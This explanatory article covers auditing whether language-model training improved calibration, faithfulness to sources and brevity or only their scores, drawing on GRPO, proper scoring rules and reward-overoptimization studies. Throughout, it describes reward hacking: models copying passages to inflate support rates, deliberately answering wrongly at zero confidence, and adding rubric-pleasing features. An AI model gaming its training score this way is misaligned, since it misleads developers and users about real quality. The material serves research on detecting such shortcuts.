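# How to tell whether training improved calibration, faithfulness and brevity or only their scores

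## What a rising score does and does not show

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI search, first learn to predict text from a very large collection of it. Developers then often train a model further by having it answer questions, using a program to score each answer, and shifting the model towards answers with high scores. The score stands in for a quality that is harder to measure, such as keeping to sources, stating confidence that matches how often the model is right, or being short without leaving out anything useful. An audit of such training tries to find out whether the quality improved or only the score.

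In an invented example, a company uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to answer questions. Its system finds a few passages for each question, and a language model writes an answer from them. A second model, the *checker*, compares each sentence of the answer with the passages and estimates whether they support it. The checker marks 87% of sentences as supported before extra training and 99% afterwards. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar figures from a real training run. Someone who relies on the system wants to know whether its answers got better.

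The share of supported claims may have risen from 87 to 99 percent because the model now leaves out claims that the passages do not support and words the rest more carefully. But the share would also rise if the model copied sentences straight from the passages, since a passage nearly always supports its own sentences, or if it wrote one safe sentence where it used to write six. The reader gains from the first change and probably loses from the other two, yet all three could produce the same rise.

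The *property* is what the developer wants to improve, here faithfulness to the sources. The *training score*, or proxy, is the number that training raises as a stand-in for the property. A *gold measure* is a more trusted measure of the same property that played no part in training, such as the verdicts of people who compare the answers with the passages. The *proxy-gold gap* is the training score minus the gold measure on the same outputs. A *shortcut* is a change in behaviour that raises the training score without improving the property, such as copying in the example. The *policy* is the model in training, and the *base model* is the same model before that training.

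Most of the literature discusses shortcuts under the name "reward hacking". The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once people aim at it. For an audit, the term should also cover cases in which the score rises but the property stays the same, which some definitions exclude because they require the property to get worse. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) reports that a prompt change in a working system raised the pass rate for its explanations, as rated by a judging model, from 23.1% to 80.0% because the explanations now used vocabulary that the judging model scored highly. The system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

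Gold measures have errors too. Wahi treats the true score as an idealisation and asks researchers to state what their independent evaluation measures. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, re-score a trained model's answers with a panel of three leading models and describe the panel as "a stronger reference, not ground truth". A gold measure also has to fit the developer's goal. In the invented case, a second checker, however accurate, would also mark the copied sentences as supported, because they are. If the developer wants a model whose own sentences are reliable, the gold measure has to be something like the error rate among the sentences the model wrote itself.

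### How training raises the score

The method behind most of the experiments on this question is reinforcement learning, and a common version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question the policy writes several answers, with some randomness so that they differ; Pham and colleagues used eight. The scorer gives each answer a number. The algorithm then works out how far each answer stands above or below its group:

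advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four answers have support shares of 100%, 75%, 75% and 50%. The mean is 75% and the standard deviation is about 18 points, so the first answer has an advantage of +1.4, the middle two have 0 and the last has −1.4. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the first answer slightly more probable and the last slightly less. It then repeats the procedure with other questions.

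An answer's advantage depends only on how its score compares with the others in its group. If all four answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update, however bad the answers were, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out. GRPO in its standard form also applies an answer's advantage to every word in it. The algorithm has no information about why the first answer scored 100%, so if copying earned that score, copying becomes more probable. This can happen without the model trying to fool the checker, because training makes high-scoring answers more common, including copied ones.

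The score can come from a model fitted to people's preferences, another language model acting as judge, or a program that compares the final answer with a known one. Training with the last kind of score is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from stored pairs of answers instead of sampling new ones during training, but it still needs a score or a preference to determine which answer in each pair is better.

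Developers often add a brake, the *KL penalty*. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a measure of how far the policy's probabilities for its answers have moved from those of a frozen reference copy, usually the base model. Training then maximises

average score − β × KL(policy ‖ reference copy)

where β sets how hard the brake bites. Pham and colleagues set it to 0.04. Others leave it out, among them Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*.

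The penalty discourages moving far from the base model, but even a small move can make the policy worse. Wahi gives an example with three possible answers, all truly worth 0, and a faulty scorer that gives the second answer a score of 1. A base model that picks each answer a third of the time has a gap of 0.33 between its average score and the true value. One policy shifts to probabilities of 70%, 15% and 15%, which gives a KL divergence of 0.28 and reduces the gap to 0.15. Another shifts only to about 33%, 40% and 27%, which gives a KL divergence of 0.013 but increases the gap to 0.40. The second policy has the larger gap, despite a KL divergence about a twentieth as large, because it picks the overrated answer more often.

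A small KL divergence does limit how much the gap can change, though. When both scores run from 0 to 1, Wahi's bound implies that the gap between them can differ from the base model's by at most 2 × √(KL/2). That limit is 0.2 at a divergence of 0.02, but a full point at 0.5, which rules out very little.

### Three properties and their usual scores

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right: of all the answers a model gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. The usual training score combines a point for a correct answer with a penalty on the stated confidence. In the version by Damani and colleagues,

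score = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. A right answer at 80% confidence earns 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, and a wrong one at the same confidence earns −0.64. The squared term is the Brier score, an example of a *proper scoring rule*: a rule whose expected penalty is lowest when the stated confidence equals the true probability of being right. The combination remains in use, for instance in *RL-ARC* (2026). Not every combination of this kind is safe. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, show that a badly designed one can reward a model for answering wrongly on purpose with low confidence.

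Even the sound version can rise when calibration does not improve, because the score also includes accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time on every kind of question and always states 70% confidence has an average score of 0.35. If, after training, it is right 80% of the time and always states 90%, its score rises to 0.63, but it still overstates its confidence by ten points. A common separate measure, the *expected calibration error*, groups answers by stated confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and share correct in each group, and averages those differences, weighted by the number of answers in each group. In this example it is 0.10 both before and after training.

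The usual score for *faithfulness to sources* is the support rate from the invented case. In Pham and colleagues' version, the checker returns a probability that the passages support each sentence. A sentence counts as supported if that probability is at least one half, and the score is the fraction of sentences that are supported. Seven supported sentences out of eight score 87.5%, while one out of one scores 100%, so the formula does not reward saying more.

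When answers include citations, faithfulness also applies to the citations themselves. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a citation as *correct* if its source supports the sentence it is attached to, and as *faithful* if the model also relied on that source. If a model writes from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then attaches a page that agrees, the citation is correct but not faithful.

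Developers usually score the third property, *brevity without loss*, with a length penalty. They apply it mostly to reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In the simplest form, given in *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026), a correct answer scores 1 − γ × length and a wrong answer scores 0. With γ at 0.0001 per token (a token is a word or a piece of one), a correct response of 2,000 tokens scores 0.8 and a correct one of 500 scores 0.95. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes a refinement that compares the length of each correct response with the average for correct responses to the same question, so that hard questions are not penalized more just because they need more work. Both versions check for loss only by checking whether the final answer is correct. If that answer is still correct, the score rises even when the shorter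 text drops a warning or a step that the reader needed.

### Comparing the changes

Most audits of these scores rest on one comparison. The auditor runs the base model and the trained model on the same items, measures both with an instrument that training never used, and asks how the change on that instrument compares with the change in the training score. With S for the training score, G for the gold measure, and 0 and 1 for before and after training, the calculation is a *difference-in-differences*:

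(S₁ − S₀) − (G₁ − G₀)

Suppose that human readers in the invented case find support for 84% of the base model's sentences and 86% of the trained model's.

| | Training score | Gold measure | Proxy-gold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 87 | 84 | 3 |
| Trained model | 99 | 86 | 13 |
| Change | +12 | +2 | +10 |

Ten of the twelve points did not carry over to the human readers. The trained model's gap is 13 points, but three of those were there before training began and should not be attributed to it. A gap that does not change may also be harmless. Wahi notes that a scorer that is too generous by the same amount on every answer still ranks the answers correctly, and training on it produces the same result as training on a scorer without that error.

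The same arithmetic applies when an auditor edits the input. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) add a few words from a model's answer to a passage it had not cited, and count how often the citation moves to that passage. They subtract the rate at which the model cites the passage without the added words, then subtract the base model's result from the trained model's. Suppose the base model cites the passage in 14 of 100 cases with the added words and in none without them, while the trained model cites it in 17 with them and 1 without. The difference-in-differences is (17 − 1) − (14 − 0) = 2 percentage points. Khan and Bhuyan compare each trained model with the exact model it came from, so differences in architecture or earlier training data cannot explain the result. They also point out that the behaviour is already common in the base model, so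 a high rate in the trained model is not by itself evidence that training had an effect.

Wahi distinguishes two meanings of "an instrument that training never used". Testing a model on new questions with the old checker can reveal that it has memorised its training items, but misses any blind spot in the checker. A new checker can reveal that blind spot, but if the questions are old, the memorising can go undetected. A careful auditor states which kind of independence the test has.

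The subtraction makes sense only when both measures share a scale, as two support rates do. An auditor comparing a Brier-based score with a calibration error can only report the two changes side by side, because their scales differ. With roughly 300 to 900 claims per model and dataset, Khan and Bhuyan could reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more, so they could not have reliably distinguished a two-point result like the one above from noise.

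Errors in the gold measure can produce a gap by themselves. If human readers misjudge one sentence in ten at random, in both directions, a real improvement of 12 points shows up in their verdicts as 9.6, and the formula gives an apparent shortcut of 2.4 points where there was none. Such errors could explain a gap of two or three points, though a gap of ten would be hard to explain that way.

A large difference shows that something other than the property moved the score, but not what it was. A small difference is reassuring only if the gold measure would have picked up the shortcut. Auditors therefore use several kinds of evidence. Some analyse the scoring formula, which they can do before training, or run experiments in which they set the true score and plot it against the training score. Others re-score the same outputs with stronger judges, ask people whether the sources support the answers,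 or count shortcuts such as copying and refusals. Auditors also edit the sources to test whether a model relies on them, and ask unfamiliar questions to test whether a gain holds outside the training material. Outside auditors examine released systems that they did not help train.

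## What the scoring formula predicts before any training

An auditor who knows the scoring formula can look for shortcuts before training starts. A shortcut is a change in the model's behavior that raises the score but leaves the property being scored unchanged. To find one, the auditor writes the average score as a function of things the model can change, such as how much it copies or how much confidence it states, and checks which changes raise the score. This calculation needs only a few measurements on the base model. It has predicted some false gains well and others badly.

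### Copying and the support rate

To find out what the support rate rewards, Pham and colleagues divide the sentences of an answer into two groups. A sentence is *copied* if a large enough fraction of its words falls inside word-for-word matches with the passages, and *authored* otherwise. Let ρ be the share of copied sentences, s_c the support rate among copied sentences and s_a the support rate among authored ones. The copied sentences add ρ × s_c to the score and the authored ones add (1 − ρ) × s_a, so

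R = ρs_c + (1 − ρ)s_a = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

If the two support rates stay fixed, the score changes linearly with ρ, and it rises with ρ whenever copied sentences have the higher support rate. With s_a = 0.80 and s_c = 0.95, a model that copies 40% of its sentences scores 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.86. If it copies 70% instead, it scores 0.905, even though one in five of the sentences it writes itself still lacks support.

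To gain the same 4.5 points with copying still at 40%, the model would have to raise s_a from 0.80 to 0.875. It would need to eliminate more than a third of its unsupported authored sentences, which is probably much harder than copying three more sentences in ten. Copying also makes improvements in s_a raise the score less, because s_a is weighted by 1 − ρ. At 70% copying, the same improvement adds 2.25 points.

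The evidence suggests that s_c is higher than s_a. Pham and colleagues sampled eight answers per question from each of four base models, on four sets of questions. According to the checker that supplied the training score, authored sentences lacked support 2.3 to 4.4 times as often as copied ones, depending on the question set. A checker might give higher scores to text that it can match word for word, so human labels matter more here. In RAGTruth, a collection of answers that people have labelled for support, 12.2% of authored sentences were unsupported, compared with 1.9% of copied ones.

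Those human figures give a slope of 0.981 − 0.878, or about 0.10, so a ten-point increase in copying adds roughly one point to the score. Going from no copying to all copying would add about ten points, so copying alone could not explain a rise of twenty. In the worked example, a score above 0.95 would mean that at least one of the two support rates had changed.

The weak point of the calculation is its assumption that support rates are fixed. If a model starts copying where it used to make mistakes, the authored sentences that remain are the easy ones, so s_a rises even though the model writes no better than before. Leaving out risky sentences has the same effect. The algebra also applies to any other kind of sentence with an above-average support rate, such as one that the question alone already supports, like "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

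GRPO compares answers only with other answers to the same question, so a slope across the whole dataset doesn't show that training will follow it. Pham and colleagues therefore also compared answers to the same question, and those that copied more scored higher for every model and every question set. They also calculated how GRPO would change the probability of each sentence in these samples, which were taken before training. Among the sentences whose probability would change, GRPO would raise it for 72.0% of the copied ones and 75.5% of the supported authored ones that contained something beyond the question. The update would barely distinguish between the two kinds, and the models they later trained with this score did copy more.

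### Proper scoring rules and the Brier score

For calibration the analysis goes further, because the scores have a mathematical theory behind them. The expected value of the Brier score, (q − c)², shows why it is a proper scoring rule. If p is the true probability of being right, a model that states a confidence of q expects a penalty of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term on the right is zero when q equals p, and the second doesn't depend on q. If a model has a 70% chance of being right, its expected penalty is 0.21 when it states 70% and 0.25 when it states 90%. The absolute difference between q and c isn't a proper score. Under that rule, the same model's expected penalty would be 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating 100%, so training with this rule would encourage overconfidence. The *logarithmic score*, −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a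 wrong one, is proper like the Brier score, but its penalty has no upper limit.

For a given answer, a proper rule gives the model its best expected score when it states its true confidence, but it does nothing to make the model choose a good answer. The leftover term p(1 − p) is zero whether the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong, so a model can get a perfect Brier score by writing nonsense and stating a confidence of 0.

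Damani and colleagues observed this when they took a model they had already trained for accuracy and trained it further on the Brier score alone. The model gave empty or trivial answers at confidence 0. Its accuracy fell to zero, and its expected calibration error was 0.00. When they applied the training signal only to the part of the output where the model assesses its answer and states a confidence, accuracy held at 62.0%.

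Their own method keeps the signal on the whole output and uses the combined reward, c − (q − c)². The paper's Theorem 1 makes two claims about it. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the probability that the answer is right. And among answers with honest confidence, the expected reward is highest for the one most likely to be right. A short calculation shows why. With honest confidence the model expects p from the correctness point and loses p(1 − p) to the Brier penalty, which leaves

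p − p(1 − p) = p²

Since p² rises with p, a better answer always pays more than a worse one.

The proof also applies to other scoring rules. When the stated confidence q is low, a proper rule penalises a right answer more than a wrong one. The theorem requires that this difference never exceed λ, the bonus for a right answer, at any q. For the Brier score, the difference is 1 − 2q, which is at most 1, so a bonus of one point is enough. For the logarithmic score, it is ln((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches 0, so no finite bonus is large enough.

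Damani and colleagues built a small task to test whether the logarithmic version fails as the theory predicts. The model saw up to five draws from a five-way lottery and had to predict the next one. It could also answer −1, which is never right, and give a confidence of 0. After training on 10,000 such tasks with the logarithmic penalty, the model answered −1 almost every time and its accuracy was 0. With the Brier penalty, it was right 34.4% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.02.

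### When a wrong answer pays better

The size of the penalty matters as much as its shape. Suppose a developer who cares a lot about calibration doubles the weight on the Brier term. With honest confidence, the model now expects

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1)

A deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 earns exactly 0, whatever the weight. The table gives the best that an honest attempt can expect.

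| Chance of being right | Brier penalty, weight 1 | Brier penalty, weight 2 | Logarithmic penalty, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

At a 30% chance of being right, an honest attempt has an expected score of 0.09 under weight 1 and −0.12 under weight 2. Under weight 2, the model scores better on average by giving up on any question where its chance of being right is below 50%. Under the logarithmic penalty, the break-even chance is about 65%.

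A model that gives up in this way states 0 confidence and is always wrong. Its stated confidence is therefore accurate, and it would score highly on a test of calibration alone. Tan and colleagues point out that overall accuracy may not reveal the problem, because it can still rise if the model gives up only on some questions while training improves its answers to the rest.

They set out what a safe reward has to satisfy. Their version has two functions of the stated confidence, f(q) for a right answer and g(q) for a wrong one, and they call the pair *non-hackable* if it meets three conditions:

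- *Interpretability*: as q rises, f(q) rises and g(q) falls.
- *Proper scoring*: for every true probability p, the expected reward pf(q) + (1 − p)g(q) is highest at q = p and nowhere else.
- *Best effort*: the expected reward with honest confidence rises as p rises.

Interpretability follows from proper scoring, so an auditor only needs to check that the rule is proper and that it rewards best effort. For a proper rule, the best-effort check takes a minute and compares rewards at a confidence close to zero, where a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. With a Brier weight of k, a right answer at zero confidence earns 1 − k and a wrong one earns 0, so k can't exceed 1. Damani and colleagues use a weight of exactly 1.

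A reward for correctness alone meets a weaker version of the conditions. The model never scores higher by being wrong, but because the reward ignores confidence, reporting its confidence honestly doesn't raise its score.

Tan and colleagues also give a more intuitive account, based on a quiz format proposed by Adam Kalai and colleagues. A right answer earns 1 point, a blank earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering raises the expected score only for someone who is more than t sure. Stating a confidence of q is like answering every quiz whose threshold t is below q and leaving the others blank. Apart from fixed bonuses, every reward that meets the weaker conditions is a weighted sum of the scores from such quizzes. No quiz gives more points for a wrong answer than for a blank, so nobody gains by answering wrongly on purpose.

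### Testing the prediction

Tan and colleagues trained three small models with rewards on both sides of the line. They ran the full set of experiments on Qwen 2.5 (3B) and a smaller set on Qwen 3 (4B) and Gemma 4 (E2B). Most runs used a variant of GRPO. The four datasets were BigMath and DeepMath-103K, which contain mathematics problems; HotpotQA, whose questions come with source passages; and HotpotQA-Modified, which drops two of the passages at random so that some questions lack information needed to answer them.

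The table gives the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 (3B) in percent after training on each dataset, for a selection of the rewards.

| Reward | HotpotQA-Modified: easy / medium / hard | DeepMath-103K: easy / medium / hard | BigMath: easy / medium / hard | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 / 42.5 / 21.0 | 53.1 / 39.4 / 41.9 | 95.4 / 75.5 / 32.3 | 65.7 |
| Correctness + Brier, weight 1 | 63.2 / 41.8 / 20.3 | 51.1 / 38.0 / 39.8 | 95.3 / 74.8 / 31.2 | 65.0 |
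| Correctness + Brier, weight 2 | 53.0 / 23.2 / 9.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 95.3 / 75.2 / 31.9 | 65.1 |
| Correctness + logarithmic, weight 1 | 20.2 / 6.2 / 2.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 93.9 / 69.8 / 27.5 | 64.7 |
| Brier alone | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 |

HotpotQA-Modified shows the predicted pattern most clearly. Under weight 2, the relative drop in accuracy was 16% on easy questions (from 0.627 to 0.530), 45% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones (from 0.210 to 0.096). A model that gave up at random would lose the same proportion at every difficulty level, so this one seems to have given up mainly where its chances were poor. The logarithmic penalty, which has a higher break-even point, removed most of the accuracy on easy questions too. Near the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with confidence 0.

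Training on either the Brier score or the logarithmic score alone reduced accuracy to almost zero on all four datasets. Both results could have been predicted from the scoring formulas without a training run.

The prediction did less well elsewhere. On BigMath, weight 2 did no visible harm, even on hard questions, where the model was right only 32% of the time on average and the formula would seem to favour giving up. One possible reason is that this average hides a mixture of questions the model nearly always gets right and others it nearly always gets wrong. The model would gain little by giving up on either kind, because p(2p − 1) is positive when p is near 1 and close to 0 when p is near 0. Weight 2 also did no visible harm on plain HotpotQA, but the average chance of success there was above one half anyway. Tan and colleagues leave it to later work to establish exactly when models exploit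 such rewards.

Teams also got different results with the logarithmic penalty. Damani and colleagues used it to train a 7B model on their own version of HotpotQA with missing passages and saw no sign of the model giving up. Its accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version. They measured this on questions that still had all the necessary passages, so they could have missed the model giving up on some harder questions, although its average accuracy on six other datasets also held up. They suspect that the outcome depends on the data and model size.

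A small change to the set-up can also close the loophole. Tan and colleagues reduced the weight of the logarithmic penalty to about 0.19. The formula still makes the reward hackable, but only at confidences below 1/203, and the model could not state a confidence below 1/202. On every dataset, accuracy stayed close to that of a model trained for correctness alone. An auditor who checked the formula but not the range of confidences the model could state would have raised a false alarm.

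Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee that accuracy will hold, either. One of the rewards that passes, the Brier-log hybrid, gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. On DeepMath-103K, training with it lowered accuracy on easy questions to 33.1%, compared with 53.1% when only correctness was rewarded. The hybrid may reward attempts at difficult questions too little. At a 40% chance of being right, an attempt with honestly stated confidence has an expected reward of 0.09 under the hybrid, 0.16 under the Brier version with weight 1, and 0.40 when only correctness counts. Giving up never has a higher expected reward than trying, but the difference is small enough that noise in training could obscure it.

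The formula also predicts whether a model will overstate or understate its confidence. For a model that is right 70% of the time, the Brier penalty with weight 1 lowers expected reward by 0.04 whether the model states 90% or 50%. Under the hybrid, stating 90% lowers it by 0.13 and stating 50% by 0.05, so a model that is unsure of its own chances does better to state a lower confidence. Tan and colleagues ordered their rewards from those that favour overstatement to those that favour understatement, starting with correctness alone, which does not penalise overstatement. The trained models mostly followed that order. The exception was Qwen 3 (4B) on DeepMath-103K, which the researchers attributed to many badly formatted answers.

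### Reward errors that do no harm

BigMath is a case where the formula had a flaw and training did not exploit it. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, offer a theory of when that happens. They study a simplified model that faces a single question with a fixed list of possible answers. Each answer has a weight, and a higher weight means a higher probability. In the simplest case, where changing one answer's weight leaves the others alone, training changes an answer's weight at a rate of

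probability of the answer × (its score − average score)

A common answer that scores somewhat above average can therefore grow faster than a rare answer with a top score. As a result, many scoring errors hardly matter. If the scorer overrates a bad answer but still places it below the average, the answer generally loses probability anyway. If the model almost never gives the overrated answer, the first factor is close to zero and the error has little effect. But the guarantee for rare answers weakens quickly as training goes on, so a shortcut that is safe to ignore in a short run may matter in a longer one.

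Some scoring errors even help training. Suppose a model gives a mediocre answer, truly worth 0.5, with probability 60%, the best answer, worth 1, with probability 5%, and a worthless one the rest of the time. The average score is 0.35, so the mediocre answer's weight grows at a rate of 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09 and the best answer's at 0.05 × 0.65 = 0.03. Training on the true score therefore starts by making the mediocre answer more common, and Shang and colleagues prove that a model can stay stuck near such answers for an arbitrarily long time. If a faulty scorer gives the mediocre answer 0, the average drops to 0.05. The mediocre answer then loses weight while the best one's grows at 0.05 × 0.95, about 0.05, so the model learns the best answer sooner than it would with the true score. For the same reason, giving partial credit for partly correct answers can slow a model's progress if it produces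 those much more often than fully correct ones.

The harmful errors are those that overrate a poor answer the model already gives fairly often. Copying is one example. Before any training on the support rate, 38.8% of the words in Qwen3.5-9B's answers to one of Pham and colleagues' question sets were already inside copied stretches, and answers that copied more already scored higher. Giving up under a double Brier weight is a less clear case, because it depends on how often the base model already gives up. An auditor can measure this by sampling a few hundred answers before training and counting how many give up.

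The theory assumes exact updates and a model much simpler than a real language model. Shang and colleagues used it to design measures of reward-model quality that give more weight to harmful errors. These measures usually tracked the trained language model's performance better than the standard measure, which counts every wrong ranking equally, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. A flaw in the formula is a good reason to check the trained model for a particular shortcut, but it is not enough to conclude that the model took it.

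## Experiments in which the experimenter sets the true score

In ordinary training nobody knows the true score of every answer, so it is hard to tell when a model starts to exploit a flaw in its training score. Plotting a smooth curve of true scores supplied by people would take many thousands of judgments, spread over many points in training. Some experimenters avoid collecting these judgments by declaring one scorer correct. They train the model on a weaker or deliberately biased scorer and record both scores as training goes on.

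The true score usually comes from a language model fitted to people's preferences. That model labels pairs of answers, and the experimenters use the labels to fit a smaller model, which supplies the training score. The true score can also come from a list of fixed values. In one of Wahi's examples, a simplified model chooses from a short list of answers whose true values are known, and a faulty scorer overrates two poor answers that the model rarely chooses at first. As optimization against that scorer gets stronger, the average true value rises from 0.31 to about 0.67, then falls to 0.40.

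### How to read the plot

A plot of such an experiment shows the training score and the gold score, which here is the score the experimenter has declared to be true. Typically both rise at first, then the gold score flattens, peaks and falls while the training score keeps rising.

By the gold measure, training improves the answers until the gold line peaks, even if the gap between the lines is already widening. More training after that makes the answers worse, but the trained model becomes worse than the base model only once the gold line drops below its starting level. A widening gap therefore isn't enough to show that training did harm, and a reader should also look at the slope and height of the gold line.

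The horizontal axis can count training steps. In a medical run in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), for example, the gold score peaked around step 240 of 600 while the training score kept rising. But the step at which a run peaks depends on settings such as the learning rate, so it helps little in predicting when another run will peak. Many researchers therefore plot the scores against the policy's KL divergence from the base model, which measures how much the policy has changed.

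The KL divergence also makes it possible to plot *best-of-n* sampling, which has no training steps at all. In best-of-n, the model writes n answers and the scorer picks the one it rates highest. The model's weights stay the same, but a larger n puts more pressure on the scorer's flaws. The standard formula for the distance is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

which gives about 1.4 for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

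### The original experiment and its curves

Later studies build on an experiment in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). All the models came from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. The gold scorer had 6 billion parameters, and the scorers used for optimization had between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold scorer labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer it rated higher as better, and the researchers trained the smaller scorers on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each small scorer, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning without a KL penalty.

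With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and the base model's gold score set to zero, two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

α controls the early rise in the gold score, β controls how quickly the gains wear off, and both depend on the scorer. The researchers found these formulas by trial and error, so a good fit alone would not be strong evidence. But they chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the base model, where its slope is infinite.

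Suppose a scorer has the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25 under best-of-n. The gold score is then d − 0.25d², and its slope is 1 − 0.5d. The slope reaches zero at d = 2, so the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of 4.

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 150 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |

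Picking from 22,000 answers gives no better result than picking from six, although the training score of the chosen answer would be much higher. For any α and β, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β).

For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals β times d. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is 1.8, at a KL divergence of about 20. Lowering β to 0.35 raises the peak to 2.2 and moves it to a divergence of about 41. In the experiment, α hardly changed with scorer size under reinforcement learning, while β fell steadily as scorers got larger, so a larger scorer allowed more training before the gold score started to fall.

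A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than the smaller one because it started with a higher score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its two scores was almost the same.

### Why the gold score turns down

Gao and colleagues distinguish two ways a scorer can mislead, the simpler of which is noise. If the training score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any gain in the training score comes from noise. The gold score therefore rises half as fast as the training score, but it never falls.

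The researchers think noise explains why the gold line rises more slowly than the training score, and that the line later falls mainly because training produces answers unlike those on which they fitted the scorer. For example, if longer answers were always better among the original examples, the scorer may give longer answers higher scores even when more text no longer helps. The experiment supports the shape of the curves more firmly than this explanation, which the researchers offer as an interpretation.

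They also found that KL divergence is a limited measure of optimization. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the base model than best-of-n for the same gain, so a divergence that is safe under one method may be too large or too cautious under the other. When they plotted the gold score against the training score instead, the two methods looked more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher gold peak. Adding a KL penalty affected the gold score much as stopping training early did. At any given divergence, the penalty raised the training score but left the gold score unchanged, which widened the gap between them. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings.

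### Other training methods and more data

The curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods without a separate scorer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to direct preference optimization and related methods, using GPT-4's choice of the better of two answers as the gold measure. The curve's typical error was half that of a simple quadratic curve. The problem therefore persists without a separate scorer, because the policy can still overfit the stored preferences.

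The original experiment showed less clearly how much additional data helps. Scorers fitted to fewer than about 2,000 comparisons performed barely better than chance, and more data helped after that, but the improvement didn't follow a simple formula. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studied the question again, using a gold scorer with 70 billion parameters and training scorers fitted to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold gain that each training scorer could deliver grew roughly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%.

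For the smallest scorer, a curve based on ln M fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. The theory behind the formula implies that the KL divergence a developer can safely allow should grow with ln M. Aouad and colleagues tested their formula by selecting and reweighting sampled answers, and they leave training a policy and using human preferences to later work.

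### Adding a known bias

In these experiments the training scorer's flaws are whatever happened to result from fitting it, so the researchers can see that the scores diverge but not which flaw the policy found or when. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a flaw of their own. In their test environment, CHERRL, a judging model grades each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria. A second judge checks whether the answer has some irrelevant feature that earns a bonus:

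training score = clean score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. An answer with a clean score of 0.5 can therefore score as high as a perfect one by including the feature. The four features were particular words, a polite closing, praise of the answer itself and a rigid layout. The gap between the two scores is just the bonus, so the researchers know it exactly, no matter how well the first judge measures quality.

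The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with each feature on two question sets, VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows instructions, and HealthBench, which covers medical questions. The model exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. In the other two, the feature was rare to begin with, and the researchers suspect the model would have needed longer to find it.

They counted exploitation as having started once the average gap reached a threshold and the feature appeared in a minimum share of the top-scoring answers. A gap of 0.10, for instance, means that one answer in five is earning the bonus. They tried twelve combinations of thresholds, took the most frequent result as the onset and kept the earliest and latest as a range. For the layout feature on VerInstruct, the onset ranged from step 301 to step 443 because the layout spread gradually. On HealthBench, where the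 feature was the use of particular words, the range was only four steps.

Comparisons between studies depend on how each defines the onset of exploitation. *SimHack* (2026), which tries to predict exploitation before training, defines onset as the first step where at least half of the sampled outputs exploit the flaw. Many of the CHERRL runs would have a later onset under that definition.

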